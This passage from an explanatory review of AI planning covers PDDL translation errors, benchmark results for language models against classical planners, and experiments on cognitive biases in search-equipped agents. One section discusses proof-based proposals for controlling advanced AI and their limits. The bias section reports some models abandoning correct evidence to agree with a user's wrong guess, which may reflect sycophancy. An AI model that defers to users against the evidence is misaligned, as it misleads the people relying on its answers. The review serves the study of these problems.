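A language model can also make mistakes when it translates ordinary instructions into PDDL. Suppose a user asks for A on B and B on C, but the model writes only "A on B" as the goal. A classical planner will unstack C, put it down, pick up A and stack it on B. This four-step plan is valid and optimal for the PDDL task, and a certificate could prove that, but it doesn't put B on C. The validator can't detect the mistake because it checks the plan against the PDDL task, not the original request.

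Max Zuo and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark that compares a model's PDDL with a correct version and allows for differences in wording. Most of the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote were solvable, but only about a quarter to a third were correct, depending on the version of the benchmark. A planner could have found a plan for many of the incorrect ones. Models have improved a great deal at planning since 2024, so GPT-4o's error rate is a poor guide to current systems. But if a newer model does mistranslate a goal, a validator still won't detect the error.

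A second model can translate the PDDL description back into ordinary language for the user to read, or the user can test the description on cases with known answers. These checks can catch many errors, but they do not prove the description is right. A proof would need a formal statement of what the user wanted, and someone would have to check that statement too.

### Could proofs make AI safe?

Some researchers want to use proofs to control AI systems far more capable than today's planners. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, proposes combining a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, as a domain description does for a planner. The specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that, according to the model, the AI's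 behavior will meet the specification. The proof may be probabilistic, showing for example that the chance of a certain kind of accident is below one in a million.

They argue mainly that tests cover only the situations someone has tried, and a powerful AI may behave differently in others. A proof covers every situation the model allows. People can also rely on the proof without understanding or trusting the AI, just as a user can trust a checked certificate without trusting the planner that produced it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach.

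Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and its conclusions apply to the physical world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. He argues that for many of the most serious risks, nobody can build a good enough model. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require modeling its effects on the human body in far more detail than biology allows. Even a good model would need accurate data about the current state of the world. And if a company supplies a machine with a proof that it is safe, somebody still has to inspect the machine to check that it matches the description and that nobody has altered it.

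Supporters can reply that a model can allow for a range of outcomes rather than predict exactly what will happen, and that a proof can cover the whole range. If a lift takes between 10 and 15 seconds to reach the next floor, the proof can show that a plan is safe for every time in that range. Engineers use safety margins in much the same way when they design bridges and aircraft. The AI could also be limited to a narrow job, with sensors that shut it down if conditions stop matching the model.

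This reply works well for lifts, warehouses and power grids, where engineers know most of what can go wrong and can restrict what the AI does. It is much weaker for an AI that designs new organisms or advises millions of people. If the model allows for everything that might happen, there may be no useful plan that anyone can prove safe, but a proof based on a narrower model may not cover the outcome that causes the harm.

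## How often do language models produce valid and optimal plans?

Language models aren't proven to produce valid plans, so researchers have to measure how often they do. The best models now find valid plans about as often as leading classical planners do. Fewer researchers have measured how often models' plans are optimal, and the rate depends heavily on the kind of task.

### Valid plans

From 2022 to 2024, most researchers who tested language models concluded that the models could not plan. The standard test was PlanBench, a set of tasks by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues. Models often failed its block tasks, even though these had at most five blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 steps. They almost always failed when the researchers replaced meaningful names such as "stack" with meaningless ones. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* concluded that models were retrieving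 something similar from their training data rather than working out what each action would change. Models that reason at length before they answer did better. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models on 93 tasks from five domains. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 in its thinking mode, each solved 59, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved 91.

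In the 2026 version of their study, Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains to reduce the risk that a model had already seen the answers. The block tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps. They also made a copy of every task and replaced all the names in the copy with random strings. This doesn't affect a classical planner, but it prevents a model from using what it has learned about words such as "truck" or "passenger".

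The table gives the number of tasks solved in each domain by two models and by Scorpion Maidu, the most successful of the three classical planners in the test.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stack blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
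| Floortile (paint floor tiles in a pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (take lift passengers to their floors) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (collect samples and images on a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (push boxes around a grid) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collect spanners and tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliver packages by vehicle) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
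| Total, out of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks depends on the mix of domains. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. If a user could pick the best planner for each domain, the three classical planners would solve 253 tasks between them and the seven language models 247. The two sides are best described as tied overall, with each much stronger in some domains.

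Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks with random names than with real ones, while GPT-5 solved 53 fewer, about a quarter of its total. Gemini's reasoning text shows that it consistently recognised the familiar puzzles under their new names in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never in the other four domains. Recognition does not seem to explain its good result, because the net loss was seven tasks in the recognised domains and seven in the others. In Transport, Gemini solved four more tasks with random names than with real ones, probably by luck. Small differences are weak evidence because each model had only one attempt per task.

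Progress has been fast. Of the 360 tasks, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 (April 2025) solved 20, and GPT-5 (August 2025) solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably did better because it was trained on problems that require reasoning. No comparable test of newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, seems to have appeared, so these figures may understate what the best models can do.

The classical planners need far less computing power than the language models. Each planner used a single processor core and 8 GiB of memory, and typically took seconds to solve a task it could solve. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than classical planners, even when they solve as many tasks. On some tasks with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro used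 its entire limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

A company that already has a PDDL description of its problem therefore has a strong reason to try a classical planner first. A language model is more useful when the description is incomplete or in ordinary language. But a validator can't check a plan against such a description, so the user loses the safeguard that made the model's plans trustworthy in this test.

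Corrêa and colleagues tested only satisficing planning. They did not measure how many of the plans were optimal, and they think classical planners still have a "decisive advantage" at optimal planning. (Language models can help there by writing a search heuristic for a classical planner, as in *LeanPlan* (2026).)

The models' reasoning text suggests that some of the valid plans were longer than necessary. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. For the three-block problem, this gives the optimal six steps. But if the only change needed in a tower of 100 blocks is to put the top block on the table, the optimal plan takes two steps, while this method, followed exactly, takes 394.

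### Following steps and ruling out alternatives

To write a valid plan, a model has to work out correctly what each action requires and changes. To be sure a plan is optimal, it also has to reason about what every possible plan must do. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that these are separate abilities in language models and that they improve at different rates.

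ACPBench Hard is a set of 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds. Some are about which actions are possible in a given state, or what would be true after an action. Others are about whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts must become true at some point in every plan. Planning researchers call these necessary facts landmarks. In the three-block problem, "the hand holds C" is a landmark, because C has to come off A before A can move. The proof that six steps is the minimum relied on this fact.

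Huang and colleagues compared several statistical explanations for the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best one gives each model two abilities and multiplies two probabilities:

P(correct) = P(the step-by-step reasoning succeeds) × P(the reasoning about what is reachable succeeds)

A model's chance of getting each part of a question right depends on how far its ability exceeds what that part demands. If it has a 90 per cent chance of getting one part right and a 20 per cent chance on the other, it answers the whole question correctly only 18 per cent of the time. Even if it always got the easier part right, that figure would rise only to 20 per cent.

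Larger models and models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were better at step-by-step reasoning, but neither size nor written reasoning helped much with reasoning about what is reachable. Huang and colleagues also gave the models files to record the states they had visited and the dead ends they had found, as a search program would. Seven of the eight models that could use this system properly were no more accurate overall than they had been with written reasoning.

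The largest models in this study had 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, so the best current models may behave differently. If they follow the same pattern, models that produce more valid plans will not necessarily produce more optimal ones.

### Block tasks with a known minimum

To count optimal plans, researchers need to know each task's optimal cost, which can be very hard to compute for large tasks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this computation by using block tasks whose optimal cost follows from a formula. Finding the shortest block plan is NP-hard in general because deadlocks can overlap, but the paper's main tasks contain no deadlocks. The goal is to stack a few particular blocks, each of which starts in a different tower, so the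 planner only has to uncover each one and put it in place.

Moving a covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does moving a goal block into position. The lowest goal block stays where it is. The minimum is therefore:

optimal cost = 2 × (number of blocks covering goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

In one of the smallest tasks, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the optimal plan takes 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

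Bohnet and colleagues work at Google DeepMind and tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro. They gave it the PDDL files and one solved example, and created four sets of tasks that grow steadily larger:

- High Towers has one goal block in a set of 12 towers, which grow to nearly 1,000 blocks tall.
- Harvest has up to 207 short towers with one goal block in each.
- The Grand Challenge increases the height of the towers, their number and the number of goal blocks together.
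- Interleaved Harvest puts two goal blocks in every tower.

| Set | Tasks | Valid plans | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 | 16 (48%) |
| High Towers | 48 | 13 | 13 (27%) |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 | 9 (21%) |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 18 | 5 (10%) |

In the first two sets, the model found no valid plan for most tasks. The valid plans it did find were all optimal, including one with 619 steps, so Bohnet and colleagues' claim that models keep to the optimal cost with "near-perfect precision" is fair for those plans. In Harvest, the model found an optimal plan for only 21 per cent of the tasks. Five more plans were valid but too long, including one that took 456 steps when 268 would have been enough.

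The percentages also depend on the size of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved the five smallest Harvest tasks optimally, so a test with only those tasks would have given it a perfect score. The results are better evidence of the task size at which the model starts to fail than of how often it fails in ordinary use.

In five of the 17 failures in the Grand Challenge, the model wrote an invalid plan with exactly the optimal number of steps. This suggests that the model had a good strategy but made a mistake in carrying it out, which is easy to do over hundreds of steps. It is hard to tell such a plan from an optimal one without running a validator.

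Summaries of the model's reasoning show it listing the blocks on top of each goal block and then removing them one at a time, which helps explain its successes. The amount of reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the optimal plan, at about 47 tokens per step. From this, Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model was following a simple procedure rather than guessing from familiar examples. They also rewrote the tasks in the first three sets as puzzles about abstract networks, with no mention of blocks or tables. Gemini 3 Pro solved 33 of these 124 puzzles optimally, compared with 38 of the original tasks.

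Interleaved Harvest shows what happens when the simple procedure is not good enough. In the best plan, the hand lifts the upper goal block off each tower and puts it straight onto the growing goal tower. Setting it down on the table first wastes two actions. Gemini 3 Pro found the optimal plan for only five of the 50 tasks. Most of its other valid plans cost between 25 and 35 per cent more than the minimum, and one cost 46 per cent more. (The paper's main text gives a success rate of about 58 per cent for both Harvest sets, but its detailed results work out at 33 per cent for Harvest and 36 per cent for the interleaved version.)

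Bohnet and colleagues also report that the model did far better than classical planners, but they gave the planners only 60 seconds per task. In that time, the satisficing planner LAMA solved 24 of the 174 tasks, and A* with the LM-cut heuristic solved at most one. When Corrêa and colleagues gave LAMA 30 minutes, it solved 28 of their 45 block tasks, not far behind Gemini 3 Pro's 35.

Even with the short limit, LAMA matched the model in the number of optimal plans found in Interleaved Harvest, with five each. LAMA's plans for eight and ten towers were optimal, while the model's were not. This contradicts the paper's statement that LAMA's plans were consistently less efficient.

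A short program that uncovers the goal blocks and stacks them in order would solve every task in the other three sets optimally and almost instantly. The achievement is that a general-purpose model found this method without being told, and sometimes carried it out for hundreds of steps. This is little evidence of how well it would handle tasks with overlapping deadlocks.

### When prices change

Outside block towers, the best plan often depends on what each step costs. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models as travel-planning agents that had to finish each task at the lowest total cost. To choose a restaurant, for example, the agent has to identify the user's preferences, search for candidates, filter them in several steps and pick one. Each step has its own tool, with a random price between 15 and 25. Other tools combine several consecutive steps and cost slightly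 more or slightly less than the separate tools together.

The search is small. If every run of consecutive steps except the whole sequence has a combined tool, there are 15 ways to complete a five-step task and 127 ways to complete an eight-step one. A standard shortest-path program would find the cheapest one in a fraction of a second.

Most of the models completed around 90 per cent of the five-step tasks, but many chose paths that cost more than necessary. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached the right answer 90 per cent of the time but took the cheapest path only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for a crude rule that picks the tool with the lowest average cost at each step.

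GPT-5 did much better, taking the cheapest path in 95.5 per cent of the five-step tasks and 74.8 per cent of the eight-step ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 83.7 to 35.2 per cent. Qian and colleagues found that models did better when they wrote out more of the possible paths before choosing, but that they wrote out a smaller share as tasks grew longer. The models were also more accurate when the price differences were larger, which suggests they did not always add up the totals.

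A plan can miss the cheapest path and still cost only slightly more. At eight steps, GPT-5's average overspend was about 59 per cent of the crude rule's, but this falls to about 6 per cent if runs with repeated or unnecessary tool calls are left out. GPT-5 therefore wasted much more on tool calls it didn't need than on slightly worse paths.

Qian and colleagues then changed the conditions partway through. In some runs, a tool stopped working or the user's preferences changed, and the agent received a message about it. In others, prices changed without notice. The price changes lowered performance the most: GPT-5 took the cheapest path about 20 percentage points less often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost 40 points less often. In the hardest version, GPT-5 took the cheapest path only 34.9 per cent of the time.

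Losing a tool altered the best path more than price changes did, but it hurt the models' performance less. Qian and colleagues suggest that price changes did more harm because the models had trouble noticing the new prices, which they had to do before they could replan. A classical planner would do no better if nobody updated the prices in its domain description. With correct prices, an optimal planner would always return the cheapest path, but GPT-5 missed it in a quarter of the eight-step tasks even when nothing changed.

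These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may well score higher. Testing whether an agent finishes tasks efficiently is still worthwhile, because its success rate only measures whether it finishes them.

### Half the time, or four times in five

A single success rate also doesn't show how reliability falls as tasks become harder. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page from the AI evaluation organisation METR, expresses this as a time horizon. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by paying people to do them. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can manage, not how long the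 agent can work by itself.

In May 2026, METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR could not give a more precise figure because its tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a second-hand report from Blockchain.News, gives the 80 per cent horizon as just over three hours.

METR's original figures for GPT-5 already showed a gap of this size. The forum user tdo (2025) gives them in *tdko's Shortform* as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. In both cases, raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 per cent cuts the task length by a factor of about five.

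Many uses of a planner need a success rate above 80 per cent, especially if several tasks have to succeed in a row. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones. As a rough illustration, if the chance of success follows a logistic curve (a smooth S-shape) in the logarithm of the task's length, horizons of 16 hours and three hours would imply a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes. Nobody has checked whether the curve holds that far out, so the true figure could be very different.

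METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50 per cent horizon therefore doesn't mean an even chance of success on every task of that length. Trying again helps with only some tasks, and only if the user can tell a good result from a bad one.

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Many of them require planning, but METR scores only the finished work, so its results don't show whether an agent failed because of a bad plan or a coding error. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and results that a program can score. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

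OpenAI reports that its agents independently complete 46 per cent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March 2026, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI warns that the increases since March may partly reflect employees giving the agents different kinds of work as the models improved.

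Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data of this kind from OpenAI and Google, that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He points out that benchmarks have to use tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which excludes much of the mess of real jobs. The comparison is not exact, since the 16-hour figure is for a different company's model on different tasks, but it is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 16-hour horizon will complete half of a company's 16-hour projects.

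METR has since tested models on much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

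## Do AI systems show cognitive biases when they plan and decide?

A success rate measures how often a model's plans work, but not whether its mistakes are systematic. A model could complete most of its tasks and still give too much weight to the first document it reads, or regularly underestimate how long projects take. Researchers test for such biases with controlled experiments, many adapted from psychology.

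### How to test a machine for bias

A typical test gives a model two versions of a problem that differ only in an irrelevant detail and should get the same answer. To test for anchoring, an experimenter can ask the model to estimate how much a market will grow, once with no number in the prompt and once after an unrelated figure of 80 per cent.

Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, turn each pair of answers into a score between −1 and 1:

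m = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Here a₁ is the answer to the neutral version and a₂ is the answer to the version designed to cause bias. The reference values y₁ and y₂ depend on the scenario, and k is 1 or −1, depending on which direction counts as bias. In the market example, both reference values could be the irrelevant 80. If the model answers 40 without that number and 70 with it, the distances from 80 are 40 and 10, so the score is (40 − 10)/40 = 0.75. A score of zero would mean that the answer was no closer to 80 with the number than without it.

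Bias tests that compare answers to two versions of a question are easier to run on a model than on a person. A person who sees both versions may guess the purpose, so psychologists often give each version to a different group. A model can answer each version in a separate session, with no memory of the other. But a model may also change its answer because of a trivial change in wording, so the experimenter needs many pairs of questions.

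### A survey of 45 models

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million answers. They wrote 220 scenarios with psychologists, used a program to fill in the details of each scenario in 25 ways, and presented each version at five levels of detail. They counted how often a model gave the answer they had marked as biased, rather than comparing pairs of answers.

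The rate ranged from 17.8 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba. Averaged over the five levels of detail, it was about 12 per cent for confirmation bias, 37 per cent for anchoring, 47 per cent for framing (responding to how a fact is worded) and 53 per cent for representativeness (judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype).

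Some of these answers are plain mistakes. In one framing example, one surgeon has an 11 per cent mortality rate and another has an 83 per cent success rate. A model that picks the second is wrong, because 89 per cent of the first surgeon's patients survive.

Other cases are more doubtful. One scenario asks whether Benjamin, who dresses casually, or James, who dresses formally, is more likely to be a photographer. Knipper and colleagues count "either" as the unbiased answer. But if photographers dress casually more often than other people do, the clothes are evidence, and Benjamin is more likely. This makes the survey's highest bias rate, for representativeness, one of its least convincing. In another example, choosing 100 coins for certain over a gamble worth 150 coins on average counts as bias, though it would be sensible for someone who needs exactly 100.

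Larger models did better up to a point. Within Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the rate fell from 57 per cent for the smallest model to 31 per cent for the one with 32 billion parameters, but the 72-billion version was no better. Knipper and colleagues attribute an improvement of up to 39.5 per cent to size, but that figure is the gap between the best and worst models in the survey, which differ in much more than size.

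The newest models in the survey date from the first half of 2025, so these rates probably don't describe current systems well.

### Agents that search for evidence

An AI agent often has to find its own evidence before it can plan. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied how this can go wrong. They created 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with a question and 19 to 29 documents, most a sentence or two long. Because the people and events are invented, a model can't answer from memory. The agent has a keyword search that returns up to three results with short extracts, and a tool that opens a document in full. Every search and opened document counts towards a fixed limit.

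Xiao and Yu ran three experiments on ten models, with 200 worlds in each of the main comparisons. The table gives the effects in percentage points. The first two columns show the rise in wrong answers when a misleading document comes first. The third shows how much less often the agent changed course after a record of fruitless work. The last shows the drop in correct answers after a user suggested a wrong one.

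| Model | Misleading document first, agent searches | Misleading document first, all evidence supplied | Fruitless work | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | none detected | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | none detected | 7.5 | none detected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | none detected | 8.0 | none detected |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | none detected | 15.0 | none detected |
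| Claude Fable 5 | uncertain | none detected | not tested | excluded |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | none detected | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | none detected | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | none detected | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | none detected | none detected | 21.5 |

(Fable 5 returned too many empty responses for a reliable result in two of the experiments.)

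Xiao and Yu tested models for anchoring by changing the order of search results. One question asks who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results always contains the same three documents: one that names the right person, one that names the wrong person and one that is irrelevant. Xiao and Yu swapped only the first two. Nine models gave the wrong name more often when the misleading document came first. When Xiao and Yu instead put all the relevant documents into the prompt, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect.

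The agent can make only three calls, which partly explains the contrast. If it searches once and opens both conflicting documents, it has no calls left and has one document supporting each name, with perhaps no way to choose between them. When all the evidence is in the prompt, the model has three documents supporting the right name and two supporting the wrong one, so it can go with the majority. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the two set-ups differ in the evidence available as well as in the need to search.

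When the sources are tied, a careful agent would say that they conflict. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89 per cent of trials, which helps to explain its small effect. GPT-5.6 Sol declined in only 8 per cent. With the misleading document first, Sol opened a document supporting the right answer in 193 of 200 trials and still gave the wrong name in 69 per cent of those. Claude Opus 5 opened such a document in only 58 trials and was never wrong in those, but it was wrong in 43 per cent of the other 142. Opus 5 would probably do better if it read more, whereas Sol needs a better way to handle conflicting sources.

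The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. For Opus 5, it was 7 points in an early version that let an agent exceed the limit by making several calls at once. It was 36 points in a version that enforced the limit on every call, and 26 in the final design. The effect was above zero for every model in every version, so its direction is much better established than its size.

**Sunk cost.** The agent had to follow a chain of four documents to find the answer, while a second chain led nowhere. Xiao and Yu gave it a made-up record of ten earlier steps along the useless chain, then checked whether any of its later searches mainly found documents from the useful chain. As a control, they used an equally long record about unrelated documents, to separate the effect of the fruitless work from that of a long prompt.

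Qwen3-Next changed course in every trial with no record, in 87 per cent of trials with the unrelated record, and in only 23.5 per cent with the fruitless one. Seven other models showed much smaller effects: they changed course at least 82 per cent of the time even after the fruitless record, and MiniMax M2.5 always changed course.

This is probably not the sunk cost fallacy as psychologists understand it. People tend to persist more when they feel responsible for the original decision, but no model behaved detectably differently when Xiao and Yu described the same work as somebody else's. The record of fruitless work also ended with a request to continue "from where you left off", which an agent might take as an instruction to stay on the same path. The result shows that earlier work can influence what an agent does, but not that the agent treats past effort as a reason to continue.

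The third experiment tested for **confirmation bias**. The user asked who wrote a fictional work and added a wrong guess: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" First-hand records from the time supported the right author, while only later records supported Corvane.

Six models became less accurate, for different reasons. GPT-5.6 Luna mostly failed to find the opposing evidence. It put the suggested name in 79 per cent of its searches, up from 14 per cent without the guess, and found any opposing document in only 20.5 per cent of trials, down from 76 per cent. The crude search tool may explain some of this, because a keyword search for a person's name favours documents that contain the name. Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing evidence but opened it much less often. MiniMax M2.5 opened it in most trials but still gave the suggested name in 45 per cent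 of those.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Because the guess came from the user, the other models' losses could reflect reliance on the user or sycophancy rather than confirmation bias. When Xiao and Yu asked the models to state their own hypothesis before searching, the only detectable change was an improvement in GLM-5. This result is only weak evidence against confirmation bias in the strict sense, because a model has little basis for a firm belief about a fictional author.

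All three experiments used tiny documents and a simple search tool, and language models graded the answers. The count of wrong answers in the anchoring test could also include answers that mentioned the wrong person without choosing them. Xiao and Yu examined 155 answers and found 20 that were miscounted in this way. Removing them cuts the effect for Opus 5 from 26 to 23 points.

### Optimistic plans

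The planning fallacy is the bias most directly related to planning. Weerasekara and colleagues measured it and eight other biases in eight models, with 300 scenarios for each. They ran every scenario with no earlier message from the user, with a neutral message, and with a message that expressed one of the nine biases.

A biased message increased the planning fallacy score in all eight models, whichever bias the message expressed. None of the other eight bias scores rose consistently across the models. A user could therefore make a model's estimates more optimistic without saying anything optimistic. But the score isn't measured in time or money, so it doesn't show how late the resulting projects would be. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also old.

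*Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning* (Last, 2026), a US Army captain's student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, is based on a real programme, the Joint Common Missile. The missile was meant to arm four kinds of aircraft. The programme's own draft plan allowed 48 months for development and $108,000 to $120,000 per missile. Independent analysts, using similar past programmes, estimated 72 to 144 months and $153,000. The armed services approved a plan to develop everything in a single step, then cancelled the programme in 2004. Its successor started with a simpler missile on fewer aircraft.

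Last gave eight models the planning documents from before the decision and asked each model 30 times to choose a strategy, a schedule and a cost. He compared the 240 results with the answers 31 acquisition professionals had given to the same questions in an earlier survey.

| | Single step | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 professionals | 22.6% | 41.9% | 35.5% |
| Seven of the models (210 runs) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
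| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (30 runs) | 70% | 30% | 0% |

The same seven models also chose the 48-month schedule and the programme's own cost range in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually chose the independent estimates. Between 42 and 57 per cent of the professionals chose 48 months, depending on how Last counts their answers.

The difference in strategy is less informative than it looks. Before answering, the professionals, unlike the models, had discussed the benefits of developing weapons in stages as part of a master's course. The documents also listed the full set of capabilities as approved requirements, so a model could have chosen a single step simply because it took the requirements as fixed. Although most of the professionals preferred stages, none proposed a plan like the one that eventually succeeded.

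Last also reports that the models showed optimism bias, anchoring, the planning fallacy, difficulty with trade-offs and confirmation bias in 87.5 to 96.3 per cent of runs, compared with 32 to 55 per cent for the professionals. These five findings overlap, because choosing the 48-month schedule is part of the definition of three of the biases, so a single choice can count towards all three. One figure must also be wrong. Last counts 231 runs with optimism bias, which by his definition requires the 48-month schedule, but the models chose that schedule in only 219 runs.

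The choice of schedule is the best evidence in the study. The models had an outside estimate based on similar programmes, and seven of them never used it. The planning fallacy typically works this way in people, who focus on the details of their own plan and neglect how similar projects turned out. Last suggests a different cause in the models: most of the documents supported the programme's plan, and the models gave too little weight to the one estimate that contradicted it. The missile was never finished, so nobody knows how long it would really have taken.

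### Does agreement mean less bias?

In Last's study, 210 runs from seven models gave the same answer, while 31 people split three ways. A manager might find the machines' consistency reassuring. But consistency shows only that there is little random variation, which statisticians separate from bias:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the missile would have taken 72 months. A model that always answers 48 has no variance, but it is wrong by 24 months every time, and averaging 210 of its answers doesn't reduce the error. If 31 people give estimates that centre on 72 with a standard deviation of 20 months, they individually do little better than the model. But if their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will typically be wrong by only 20/√31, or about 3.6 months.

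Different models probably make related errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways, and in this study every model also read the same documents in the same order. A shared answer may therefore reflect a shared error, and only comparison with an outside standard can show whether it does. The independent estimate provides that standard for the schedule, and it suggests a shared bias. The models' agreement on strategy could reflect their reading of the requirements.

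Disagreement is useful in practice because it shows a manager that a decision is uncertain. A manager gets no such warning when seven models all give the answer 48 months. But disagreement isn't a virtue in itself, because the professionals all had the same information and at most one of their three strategies can have been the best, although Last treats their variety as a strength.

### What reduces bias?

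Adding detail to a prompt often reduces bias, but it can also increase it. In the survey by Knipper and colleagues, adding context and instructions reduced availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind) from 28 to 13 per cent of answers. Similar changes increased overattribution (explaining people's behavior by their character and overlooking their circumstances) from 33 to as much as 48 per cent. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the extra detail drew attention to the misleading parts of the scenario.

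Extended reasoning does not always reduce bias. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, gave biased answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. But a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Meta's Llama had the same overall rate as Llama 3.3 at that size, 26 per cent. Knipper and colleagues find a consistent benefit only for framing, where working through the arithmetic often helps.

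In Last's study, reasoning did not change the strategy or the schedule. The thinking versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave the same answers as the standard versions. Claude Opus 4.6, which Last used as a reasoning model, did not use the independent estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often used without extended reasoning. More reasoning won't correct a bias if the model uses it to justify the same choice.

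Specific instructions can work much better. Xiao and Yu told six models either to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" or to open at least one source for each possible answer, then repeated the wrong-guess test. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of correct answers.

| Model | Effect of the wrong guess | Told to search for opposing evidence | Told to read both sides |
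|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | −1.0 | −2.0 |

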